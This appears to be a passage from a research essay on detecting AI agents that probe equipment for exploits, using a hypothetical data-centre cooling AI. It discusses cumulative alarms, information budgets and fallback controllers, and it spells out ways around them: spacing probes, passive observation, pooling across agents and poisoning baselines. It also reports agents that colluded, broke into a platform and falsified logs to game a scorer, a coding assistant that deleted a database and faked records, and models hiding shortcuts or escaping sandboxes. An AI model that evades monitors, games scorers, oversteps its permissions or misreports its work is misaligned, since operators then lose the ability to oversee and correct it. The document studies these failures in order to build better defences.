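In a standard method from the researchers Ramírez and Geffner, a planner solves two problems for each goal *G*. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O*, and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

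*P*(*O* | *G*) ≈ *e*^(−*β*Δ) / (1 + *e*^(−*β*Δ)).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

Suppose the cooling AI sweeps the fans on a mild morning. If its only goal is to cool the servers, the sweep adds 2 units of cost, so Δ is 2. If its goal is to find the speed that shakes the disks, any other method would add 3 units more than the sweep, so Δ is −3. With *β* equal to 1, the formula gives 0.12 for the cooling goal and 0.95 for the learning goal. The sweep therefore favours the learning goal by about eight to one, though the final probability also depends on how rare such goals are. Even a high probability would not show whether the AI wanted to protect the disks or damage them.

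*Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to goals about knowledge. The main tests used small imaginary worlds, such as a villa where an agent moves between rooms sharing secrets with the guests, and the goals concerned which guests would learn what. The program had to identify the true goal from a list of seven. When given at least 40 per cent of the agent's actions, it ranked the true goal first or tied for first whenever it finished in time. With only 10 per cent, it did so in 85 to 100 per cent of problems. One planner took about 16 minutes on some of the harder problems, and a faster setting that accepted wasteful plans was much less accurate.

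In another test, an agent called Eve walked towards the place where she wrongly believed a colleague was. An observer who knew about Eve's mistake identified her destination in 90 to 100 per cent of problems, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for an observer who thought Eve knew the colleague's true position.

A plant's monitor could easily make the second observer's mistake. If it wrongly assumed that the AI had already read the technicians' sweep results, it would have no reason to interpret another sweep as an attempt to learn. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* gives a formula for inferring an agent's goal and its beliefs together. With it, the monitor could consider both the possibility that the AI knows the bad speed and the possibility that it is looking for it, though the calculation would be larger.

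Listing the possible goals is harder. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that the standard definition of goal recognition assumes the true goal is on the list. If nobody has thought of resonance, nobody will add "learn which fan speed shakes the disks", just as a model that omits resonance gives the sweep no information value.

A more general kind of entry might help. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent that sets itself explicit learning goals. It tries to make each pair of object types touch if it hasn't yet seen them interact, and it needs no prior idea of what will happen. A monitor's designers could do the same for controls and sensors, as in the narrower catch-all hypothesis, by listing the goal "learn how control A affects sensor B" for each pair.

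### Adding up weak evidence

Any one action is weak evidence of probing, so the monitor has to combine many of them. A cumulative test keeps a running score *S*. After each action, it updates the score to

max(0, *S* + ln[*P*(action | task plus probing) / *P*(action | task only)]).

Suppose one of the designs above sorts the AI's actions into ordinary ones and ones that look like probes. An AI that does only its task produces a probe-like action with probability 0.02, and an AI that is also probing does so with probability 0.2. Each probe-like action then adds ln(0.2/0.02), or about 2.3, to the score, and each ordinary action adds ln(0.8/0.98), or about −0.2. If the alarm is set at 6.9, three probe-like actions in a row trigger it.

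The score has a floor of zero so that the agent can't build up credit. Without the floor, a day of ordinary work at one action a minute would lower the score by about 220 on average, enough to cancel more than 90 probes. The robot that cancelled its own alarm in the swarm experiment benefited from a similar flaw.

However, the floor doesn't help against an agent that waits long enough between probes. After a probe, about a dozen ordinary actions bring the score back to zero, so the earlier probe no longer affects it.

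| Ordinary actions between probes | Probes needed to trigger the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 11 | 67 |
| 12 or more | The alarm never sounds |

If an AI tests eleven fan speeds at one command a minute, with twelve ordinary commands between one speed and the next, the sweep takes 131 minutes, about two hours longer than it would without the ordinary commands. The score never rises above 2.3.

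The test also raises false alarms. If probe-like actions occur independently in ordinary work, three in a row will happen by chance about once every three months, and looser clusters will cause more false alarms. The actions probably aren't independent, though, because one hot afternoon can make many commands look strange.

### Information budgets

A monitor can catch slow probing by keeping a long-run information budget. It totals the agent's unexplained information gathering over days or months, without letting ordinary actions cancel any of it, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. The simplest budget counts probe-like actions. The cooling AI would ordinarily produce two or three of these in 131 minutes, so the eleven in the slow sweep would stand out.

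But the AI could slow down further and test one speed a day. Over eleven days, ordinary work would produce about 317 probe-like actions, with a standard deviation of about 18, and the sweep would add only eleven. If the operators set the limit at 328, an AI that wasn't probing would exceed it in roughly one period out of four, and the probing AI would still stay within it about half the time. Counting over a longer period makes detection harder, because the chance variation grows while the sweep still needs only eleven probes.

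Separate budgets for separate subjects would work better. One budget could count only the different fan speeds at which the AI has read the disk error counts. If the cooling task rarely requires those counts, there would be few routine readings to mask the probing, and eleven readings would stand out even over several months.

The drawback is that each pair of control and sensor needs its own budget, so a plant with 20 controls and 100 sensors needs 2,000. Even if each budget gave a false alarm only once in a thousand months, the operators could expect two false alarms a month. Normal operation would also use up many of the budgets, because a year of changing weather takes the fans through most of their range. The operators could reset the budgets from time to time, but a patient AI could then resume probing after each reset.

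### Detectors for model copying

The closest tested analogue comes from companies that sell access to machine-learning models over the internet. A rival can send a model thousands of queries and use the answers to train a copy. The company has to distinguish these probes from ordinary customers' queries.

An early detector worked much like an information budget, measuring how much of the range of possible inputs a customer's queries had covered and raising an alarm when the coverage passed a limit. *PRADA* (2018) notes that nobody had measured that detector's false alarms, which might be frequent because honest customers can also explore widely.

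For each new query, PRADA calculates the distance to the same customer's most similar earlier query that received the same answer. An honest customer's distances should roughly follow a bell curve. Copying programs often make artificial queries at carefully chosen distances from earlier ones, which produces spikes in the curve. Once it has 100 distances, PRADA begins to test how well they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

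On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA caught two copying methods after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms in the tests. It took 5,560 queries to catch a third method, but that method was also slow to learn anything. On a model that recognises traffic signs, PRADA never caught one method at its safest setting. A stricter setting caught it after 440 queries, but gave many false alarms when the queries were successive photographs of a sign taken from an approaching car.

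The alarm could also come late. By the time PRADA detected the best digit-copying method, the copy's agreement with the original was already about 83 per cent, compared with 98 per cent after a full attack of roughly 100,000 queries. A copier who knew how the detector worked could avoid detection by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries, or by spreading the queries over several accounts.

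PRADA did not transfer well to language models. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA's test suits attacks that mix real images with synthetic ones. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tried it on text queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49 per cent of copiers.

Their own detector examines 1,500 queries at a time. A language model converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector compares the batch with a sample of past honest queries:

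difference = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If the queries in both groups cover the same subjects in the same proportions, the difference is close to zero. The designers set the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with each other, so they needed no examples of attacks.

Across 14 pairings of copiers and honest users, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3 per cent of honest batches and caught every batch that came entirely from a copier. When copying queries made up 10 per cent of a batch, it caught 93.7 per cent of batches. At 5 per cent, it caught 59 per cent. In a test of batch size on five of the pairings, with copying queries at 5 per cent, the detector caught 74.4 per cent of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2 per cent of batches of 100.

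Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the copying queries to look more honest. In one experiment at the 5 per cent level, this reduced detection from 84 to 70 per cent, but also the copy's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent. This suggests that disguising probes can make them less informative.

The detector depends heavily on a sample of honest queries. When the researchers replaced 5 per cent of that sample with copying queries, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7 per cent, and batches in which 5 per cent of the queries came from a copier became almost undetectable. An AI that probed slowly while operators recorded its normal behaviour could spoil a plant's monitor in the same way.

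Physical probing is in some ways harder to detect than model copying. A copier usually needs hundreds or thousands of queries, while the cooling AI needs only eleven fan settings. In a batch of 1,500 actions, that is 0.7 per cent, far below the level at which Liu and colleagues' detector starts to perform poorly. A company that rents out a model can also log every query, since they all pass through its servers, whereas the cooling AI may not need to send any unusual command.

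A company watching for customers who are trying to copy its model can compare each customer with the rest. This is harder in a plant, which may have only one AI in one building, and the previous controller's records are a poor guide to what a better one should do. The company also knows what a copier is trying to learn, because it owns the model, while the plant's operators would be looking for attempts to learn about an effect they may never have heard of.

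## How often would the warning be false, and when would it be absent?

Much of the information gathering in a plant is assigned work. Technicians calibrate a thermometer by changing the temperature and checking that the reading follows. When a fan seems weak, a good controller varies its speed to tell whether the motor or the sensor is at fault. An AI installed to save power is supposed to try settings that nobody has used before. A monitor that looks for probing could flag any of these activities, so it has to distinguish them from the rare probe that leads to harm.

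### Ten days in a million

Suppose ten out of a million agent-days (an agent-day is one agent working for one day) contain probing towards a real exploit. This rate is invented, because nobody has measured it. If a detector catches 90 per cent of those ten days and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others, it raises nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

Write *p* for the share of days with harmful probing, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is

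*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the example, 0.09 per cent of alarms are true, or about one in 1,100. Lowering the false-alarm rate would increase this share far more than improving detection, since a detector that never missed would produce only ten true alarms instead of nine.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
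| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 9 in a million | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Liu, Guo and Dong's detector for model copying gave false alarms on 0.3 per cent of honest batches. If the same rate applied to agent-days, the operators would get more than 300 false alarms for every true one.

A single plant running one agent would have far fewer alarms. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per day, the operators would get three or four false alarms a year, which would not take much work to check. But a million agent-days is about 2,700 years of work for one agent, so they would get a true alarm only about once in 300 years. Nearly all the alarms would be false, and the operators would soon come to expect every alarm to be false.

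It would also be hard to show that a detector is good enough. If the chance of a false alarm on a harmless day is *f*, the chance of no alarm in *n* harmless days is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *f* is below 9 in a million, the operators need about 333,000 harmless days without an alarm. That would take one plant over 900 years. A company with a thousand similar plants could do it in 11 months, provided that a heatwave or a software fault didn't affect many of them at once.

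The base rate might change over time, though. Copies of the same AI tend to behave alike, so all ten bad days might follow one software update. If they fell within the first thousand agent-days after it, the same detector would raise nine true alarms and about ten false ones in that period. An alarm just after an update would then deserve far more attention than one at other times.

### Declaring experiments in advance

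Operators can remove many false alarms by keeping a register of planned experiments. Whoever plans an experiment records what it will change, what it will measure and when. The monitor then reacts only to actions that don't match an entry.

To cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 9 in a million, the register would have to account for all but about nine of the 10,000 false alarms. If it accounted for 99 per cent of them, 100 would remain, still eleven for every true alarm.

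Each entry also has to name the sensors. If an entry lists only "fan sweep, Tuesday morning", the AI can read the disk error counts during the sweep and learn the bad speed with the operators' permission. Reading the disk counts departs from the plan if the entry names only fan speed and air pressure as the sensors to be read. This is an improvement because a program can check whether an action matches a written plan much more easily than it can decide whether the action looks like an experiment.

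Whoever approves the register's entries takes on part of the problem. An AI that writes its own entries could describe a harmful probe as a routine test, and a person would have to notice that the test didn't fit its stated purpose. An engineer might manage this in a cooling plant, where most experiments are familiar.

Monitoring would be much harder with an AI employed as a scientist. Experiments are most of its work, and good ones lead to others that nobody planned, as happened in the DiscoverPhysics tests. If a person must approve every new experiment, the work can go no faster than the approvals. If the AI has advance approval for "further tests as needed", it can run almost any experiment. Its job may also be to find effects that existing models leave out, which would require the same kind of information gathering that the monitor is supposed to flag.

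### When no alarm sounds

The calculation above overstates the monitor's performance in one respect, because it counts only days on which the agent probes. An agent that has already learned of an effect, from existing data or from blind search during training, has no reason to probe for it. If 40 per cent of exploits needed fresh probes, a detector that caught 90 per cent of probing would warn of only 36 per cent of exploits. Nobody knows what share of exploits actually needs fresh probes, but it probably falls over time for any given kind of equipment, since people keep publishing measurements and later models train on them.

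Passive observation also leaves little trace. Suppose that each day the weather determines which of eleven speeds the cooling plant's fans run at, with every speed equally likely. An AI that only read the disk error counts would have data for all eleven speeds after about 33 days on average, without sending any unusual commands. Its evidence would be weaker than evidence from a deliberate sweep, because the fans run fast on hot days and a rise in disk errors might come from the vibration or from the heat. A sweep separates the two by changing the fan speed while the weather stays the same. Passive observation is therefore slower and less conclusive, but some agents can tolerate the delay and uncertainty.

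An agent can also probe a system while doing useful work. A controller often has two options that serve its task about equally well, one of which reveals more about the system. An agent could always choose the more revealing option without doing its task any worse. In principle this pattern is detectable, because a controller with no preference between two equal options would choose the revealing one eleven times in a row only once in 2,048 tries. But monitors have to know which option is more revealing, and they can't work that out from a model that omits the resonance. An honest controller that was learning as it worked might also make the same choices.

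An agent may also skip the test and act on a guess. Suppose one of eleven fan speeds is harmful and a hostile agent gets a single attempt. If it guesses, it succeeds with probability 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If it tests first, it finds the harmful speed, but the monitor stops it with probability *c*, so it succeeds with probability 1 − *c*. Guessing is better once *c* is above about 91 per cent. A monitor that caught 95 per cent of tests would therefore lead a calculating agent to guess, and the operators would get no warning.

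The monitor would still have cut the chance of harm from near certainty to 9 per cent. That figure holds only if the AI gets just one guess. If a wrong setting looks like ordinary work, the AI can guess again the next day.

Lastly, many agents can pool what they learn. If eleven plants are identical, the AI in each can test one speed and pass on the result. Each plant's monitor then registers only one probe-like action, too few to trigger the cumulative test. Adding up actions across the fleet doesn't solve this, because at the rates in the earlier example, a thousand plants produce about 29,000 innocent probe-like actions a day, with a standard deviation of about 170, and eleven more would be too few to detect. Pooling is most useful for mass-produced equipment and would help less with the resonance, which depends on the individual rack.

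### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, agents attacking software pooled knowledge on a large scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

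The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they hoped data at Hugging Face would show how this check worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

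This is evidence that information seeking can be a motive for harm. It resembles the prediction by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that capable agents would investigate where their reward comes from. But it involved no unmodeled physics and no safety proof. A probing monitor also needs the information gathering to come before the harm, and here the agents broke in to try to get the information, so an alarm raised only after the gathering ended would have come too late.

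However, the agents had been discussing ways to trick the scorer since 8 July, when their main message board appeared, and they did not break into Hugging Face until 11 July. A monitor that flagged unexplained interest in the scorer could have given more than two days' warning, as could a simpler one that checked whether supposedly isolated agents were in contact.

Some of the pooled experiments would also have stood out, because pooling hides probes best when each agent gives up little. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and others that recruited volunteers from among agents with little of their budget left. A volunteer gave up a lot for something that didn't help its own task, and a measure of unexplained sacrifices is meant to catch this.

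The investigation's transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data.

### Training against the alarm

Some ExploitGym agents also tried to change the record they expected the scorer to read. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified actions, all small in scale as far as the investigators could tell. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. A monitor that relies on logs to detect probing would be vulnerable to the same kind of tampering if the agent could reach the logs.

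Developers can create a similar pressure by using the alarm in training. If an agent loses points whenever the alarm sounds, it can avoid the loss by giving up probing or by probing in ways the monitor misses. Both earn the same points, so the training signal doesn't favour giving up probing.

Discarding the agents that set off the alarm has a similar effect. Suppose developers train 100 controllers, of which eight probe openly and two probe quietly, and the monitor detects only open probing. Discarding the eight reduces the share that probe from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. But the monitor used to catch eight of the ten probing controllers, and it now catches neither of the two that remain. Developers who took its silence as proof of safety would be wrong about those two.

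Something similar happened in a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly extended to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 per cent refers to how often terms related to such cheating appeared. Over the same run, features of the solutions that go with cheating became 26 per cent more common, so the model had not stopped cheating. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the terms stayed roughly as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run with the penalty was small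 and was not part of a released model. Even at the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was worse evidence than before but still of some use.

A cooling AI's written reasoning could greatly reduce both kinds of error. A note that the fans are sweeping because a motor sounds weak might explain a false alarm, and a note about disks might reveal a probe that looked like ordinary work. But the UK AI Security Institute's December post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Penalties are one cause, and improvements in initial training may also contribute. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are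 better at predicting text before any further training are also better at solving problems without writing out the steps. Developers could therefore avoid all mistakes like Google's and still have less reasoning to read.

Monitors that read only actions can fail too. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports a test in which the same British institute told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so its undetected escapes came to about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated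 steps. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

Breaking out of a sandbox is a different task from probing a fan, but the result is a reason for caution about the 90 per cent detection rate used in the base-rate calculation, because a rate measured on one generation of AI may be too high for the next. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the institute's post, say some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

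### Combining weak signs

Intelligence agencies have long had to give warnings based on pieces of evidence that are each weak. During the Cold War, American analysts watched for troop movements and equipment build-ups that might come before an attack. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts the analysts' method, called indications and warning, to AI systems that escape human control. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication is evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

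The seven proposed indicators include deception, scheming, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Physical probing is not among them, but "unexplained experiments on equipment" could be added. The warning level rises from 0 to 5 as evidence accumulates. Level 1 means researchers have seen the behaviour only in laboratories or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. The description of level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, and level 5 means human controls have failed.

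Three signs together could be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the detector from the base-rate example is combined with others that are equally accurate but look for different signs, and operators respond only when all of them raise an alarm. If the detectors' errors are independent, false alarms nearly disappear.

| Detectors that must agree | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
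|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two, independent | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Three, independent | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |
| Three, often wrong together | 7.3 | 2,500 | 0.3% |

If each added detector also reacts to half of the false alarms that the earlier ones let through, as in the last row, almost all of the benefit disappears.

Signs of trouble often share a cause. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss and falsely told its user that recovery was impossible. They class such behaviour under deception, self-preservation and scheming, which makes three indicators, although all three describe the same cover-up. They also call the incident isolated and quickly contained. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What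 We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses the method on the Hugging Face break-in and other recent incidents and finds several worrying behaviours converging, but these may also share a cause.

In the cooling plant, unusual fan speeds and frequent reading of the disk error counts would be a poor pair of signs, because a heatwave could cause both. Unusual fan speeds and an altered log would be a much better pair, because a heatwave wouldn't alter the log.

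## What should happen after an alarm, and what could replace one?

Most alarms from a probing monitor would be false, so operators need some responses they can use every time without much effort or disruption. *Towards Safe World Models* lists possible responses to mismatch alarms, from taking another reading to switching to a backup controller or stopping. Cooling plant operators could similarly grade their responses to suspected probing.

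| Response | What it costs | What the AI can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and review it | An engineer's time | Finish the sweep and use the result |
| Stop the sweep | Readings the AI may have needed for its job | Use what it has already learned |
| Allow only tested fan speeds, and block access to disk error counts | Savings from new settings | Exploit an effect that occurs at a tested speed |
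| Hand over to the fallback controller | All the AI's savings, plus the risk of the switch | Nothing in the plant until people reconnect it |

When the monitor stops a sweep, it should return the fans to the speed they ran at before the sweep, because freezing them at their current speed may hold them at the resonance.

A response is worth using if

*q* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the alarm is true, *L* is the loss the response would prevent, and *c* is its cost. In the earlier example, vibration ruins disks worth 200 units, and a day without the AI's best settings costs about 1 unit. If one alarm in 1,100 is true, a response that prevents the loss is worth about 0.18 units per alarm. That might pay for a quick review, but not for a day on the fallback controller. Just after a software update, when nearly half the alarms might be true, the response is worth about 95 units,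 and the operators should hand over at once. They should also hand over at once if the possible loss is a million units, because preventing it is worth about 900 units per alarm even at the lower rate.

Reviewing an alarm before acting on it also makes sense because probing can be a safety measure. For example, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* suggests that a humanoid robot on ground of uncertain friction could test its footing before it steps. A monitor that looks for probing might raise an alarm about this kind of test.

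### Handing over the cooling plant

Real plants can switch between a learning agent and an older controller. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested an agent on the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use building. For three months at each site, the agent and a rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. Under the agent, the plant used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. These savings are a rough estimate of what operators lose while a fallback controller runs the plant.

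The fallback controller that takes over after an alarm could cause the failure the alarm was meant to prevent. Suppose an alarm sounds while the cooling AI is sweeping the fans through their speeds. The monitor blocks the AI's commands, and the fallback takes over. It may be designed to run the fans at full speed when in doubt, which is the safest choice in the original world model because more air means cooler servers. But the alarm suggests that fan speed may affect the disks in a way the model omits, and in Sondur and colleagues' tests, full fan speed slowed the disks most.

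A fallback has to be safe under both the original model and the suspected effect. Suppose the air stays cool enough at any fan speed above 35 per cent, and years of records show healthy disks at speeds up to 45 per cent. The fallback can then hold the fans at 40 per cent. On a hot afternoon, when cooling requires 70 per cent, no speed meets both conditions, and the operators have to move computing work elsewhere until 45 per cent is enough. Designers can choose this fallback without knowing about resonance, as long as they have settings with a long record of keeping the disks healthy and the air cool.

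*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a general version of this idea. The controller stays safe under every model that is still feasible, and it can become less cautious as observations rule models out.

A handover can fail even after a correct alarm. *Towards Safe World Models* explains that the system may already be past the point where the backup can recover, or the backup may start from a different state than the one its designers checked. A rule in Luo and colleagues' plants could cause this kind of problem. To protect the chillers, which cool the water, it limited them to turning on and off once every two hours. If the AI had just switched one off, a backup might be unable to restart it and might have to run the fans above 45 per cent to compensate.

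One remedy is model predictive shielding, which allows each of the AI's commands only if the backup could still reach a safe state afterwards. This restricts the AI even when there is no alarm, but it keeps the backup available for when the operators need it.

Choosing the right fallback can also take time. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes AESOP, a system in which a fast detector flags anomalies and a slower AI model picks the response. While the slower model chooses, a controller keeps the possible fallbacks feasible. AESOP reached a safe region in every test scenario, far more often than a planner that ignored the slower model's delay.

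### Failures that spread to the safeguards

A monitor and a fallback can fail together if they depend on the same equipment. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that one fault in sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the decision to permit an action and the fallback. Suppose the monitor and the fallback each fail in one emergency in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail in one emergency in 10,000. If a shared thermometer causes a tenth of each one's failures and the rest are independent, both fail in about one in 900.

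A faulty sensor could also cause problems when a simple fallback takes over from the agent. Luo and colleagues' temperature sensors drifted over time, and the agent learned to correct for some of the error. A simple fallback would use the readings uncorrected, so a fault that was harmless under the agent's control could cause problems after the handover.

Shared assumptions may be more dangerous for a probing monitor than shared sensors. If the engineers who left vibration out of the world model also decide which sensors the monitor watches and which fan speeds the fallback uses, they could overlook vibration in those decisions too. A separate team would be less likely to make the same mistake.

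But separate teams can misunderstand each other. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that monitors, planners and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) may each be built on a different interpretation of acceptable risk or operating limits. In the plant, the monitor's designers might call a fan speed "tested" after trying it on one rack, while the fallback's designers take "tested" to mean safe for every rack. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules for switching between redundant systems introduce new failures, which research on safety algorithms seldom covers. Engineers therefore need to test the whole handover as well as its parts.

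### Limiting what a missed probe can lead to

A monitor will miss some probes, so it matters how long the AI can build on what it learns from them. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed limited deployment periods, which do more to curb probing if the operators also erase the AI's memory at each renewal.

The slow sweep tests one fan speed a day for eleven days. If the operators erase the AI's memory every week, it can test only seven speeds before starting again. That would stop an exploit that needs all eleven results, but an AI that needs only the bad speed has a 7 in 11 chance (64 per cent) of finding it within the week and can then use it immediately. Erasing the memory every day leaves one test per period, but an AI that picked a speed at random each day would still have a 94 per cent chance of hitting the bad one at least once in 30 days. Frequent erasure therefore works best against exploits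 that require many separate discoveries.

The drawback is that the AI also forgets useful things. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far, and the savings grew during the trial, possibly because the model was learning. Operators could keep the fan and temperature records and delete only the disk readings. They would then have to verify the retrained AI before giving it control. *Towards Safe World Models* suggests first running an updated system without full authority, and returning to the previous version or tightening the operating limits if problems appear.

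### Using an alarm to improve the model

Even an innocent sweep can show engineers what their world model lacks. In the cooling plant, technicians could repeat the sweep on a spare rack whose disks hold nothing important. If disk errors rise when the fans run near 60 per cent of full speed, the designers can add the resonance to the model as a rule that disks may fail when the fans stay between 55 and 65 per cent for more than a few seconds. The verifier will then reject any schedule that keeps the fans in that range for longer than that.

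*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes automating a similar loop. In one example, a warehouse robot finds a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although forklifts may drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified. If a blocked corridor makes the robot's task description outdated, a language model revises the description and writes a new world model as a program that the verifier can check. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent. Resonance would be harder to handle than a blocked corridor, because a person or program would first have to propose vibration as something to model.

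Investigating an alarm can also create dangerous knowledge. An AI that swept the fans innocently may not have worked out which speed is bad, but the technicians' report will state it. If the AI or its successor reads the report, it will no longer need to probe. Hiding the report may not be enough, because an AI that sees the verifier reject every schedule between 55 and 65 per cent can work out the reason. The AI can't exploit this in a plant where the new verifier checks every command, but it could in a similar plant that still uses the old model, so operators should update all the plants together. Better still, they could mount the disks on rubber, which would weaken the effect itself.

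For disks, a confirming test risks only a spare rack. If the suspected effect could release a toxic gas, the test might cause the harm the operators were trying to prevent. They could instead treat the effect as real and block the actions that might trigger it. But if the effect doesn't exist, they will keep an unnecessary restriction because they will have no evidence for lifting it.

### Safeguards that need no warning

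The warning depends on five premises, from the AI lacking some knowledge to the alarm coming in time. Other safeguards depend on fewer of them.

The simplest replacement for an alarm is the rule from the 2023 discussion of Dalrymple's plan, which rejects any action unless the world model can confidently rule out harm. The person who had asked about undiscovered security holes later said it seemed easier to show that one action was very unlikely to exploit a hole than to show that a computer had no holes. They still doubted that a competitive method was close. If the rule worked, all five premises would be unnecessary, because it would block the harmful action itself, even from an AI that already knew the bad fan speed.

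But a model with no variable for vibration would still approve the bad speed, so the designers would have to reject unfamiliar actions as well, which would block many improvements.

Luo and colleagues' agent sometimes rejected all its options. Every five minutes it considered up to about 100,000 combinations of settings and discarded those it predicted would break a limit, with a margin for uncertainty. When none remained, the engineers had to find the conflicting limits and relax them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the plant's older controller handled such cases.

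Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the caution into the agent. Their agent assigns a probability to each possible model of the world and updates these as it learns. It then collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level *β*, and follows the plan *π* that maximises

min *V*ₘ(*π*) over the collected models *m*,

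where *V*ₘ(*π*) is the expected reward of the plan in model *m*.

Suppose the cooling agent gives probability 0.90 to no resonance, 0.06 to a resonance at 60 per cent of full speed, and 0.04 to one at 80 per cent. With *β* at 0.95, it considers only the first two models, so it avoids 60 per cent if a resonance there would be harmful enough but ignores the danger at 80 per cent. With *β* at 0.97, it considers all three.

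Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor, either a person or a controller that people already trust, act in its place. The agent defers when it expects the mentor to do sufficiently better than its worst-case estimate of its own performance. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that for any event in a broad class, designers can set *β* high enough that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to know in advance which event to worry about.

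This too would make all five premises unnecessary, but the proofs assume that one of the agent's models describes the world correctly. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption almost harmless by including every computable model, but no computer could finish the resulting calculation. A practical version would need a shorter list of models, which might omit resonance. The agent would also give up most exploration, which can be valuable. Luo and colleagues, for instance, trained their model only on the learning agent's data, although the older controller had produced about ten times as much. The older controller had repeated the same settings so often that its records revealed little about the effects of other settings.

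Dalrymple and colleagues mention specifications under which the AI has no incentive to learn anything about the outside world. The designers could try this by scoring fan schedules only inside the world model, so that nothing the AI learned about the real plant would improve its score. If they succeeded, nobody would have to detect probes or distinguish them from ordinary work. The approach still assumes that a harmful exploit requires new knowledge, and it may not remove a habit of exploring. Rentschler and Roberts's agent kept exploring slot machines even when it got no credit for later rewards. An AI that learned nothing about its plant would also get worse at its job as the plant changed. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose capacity as scale and dirt build up, then recover as soon as someone cleans them.

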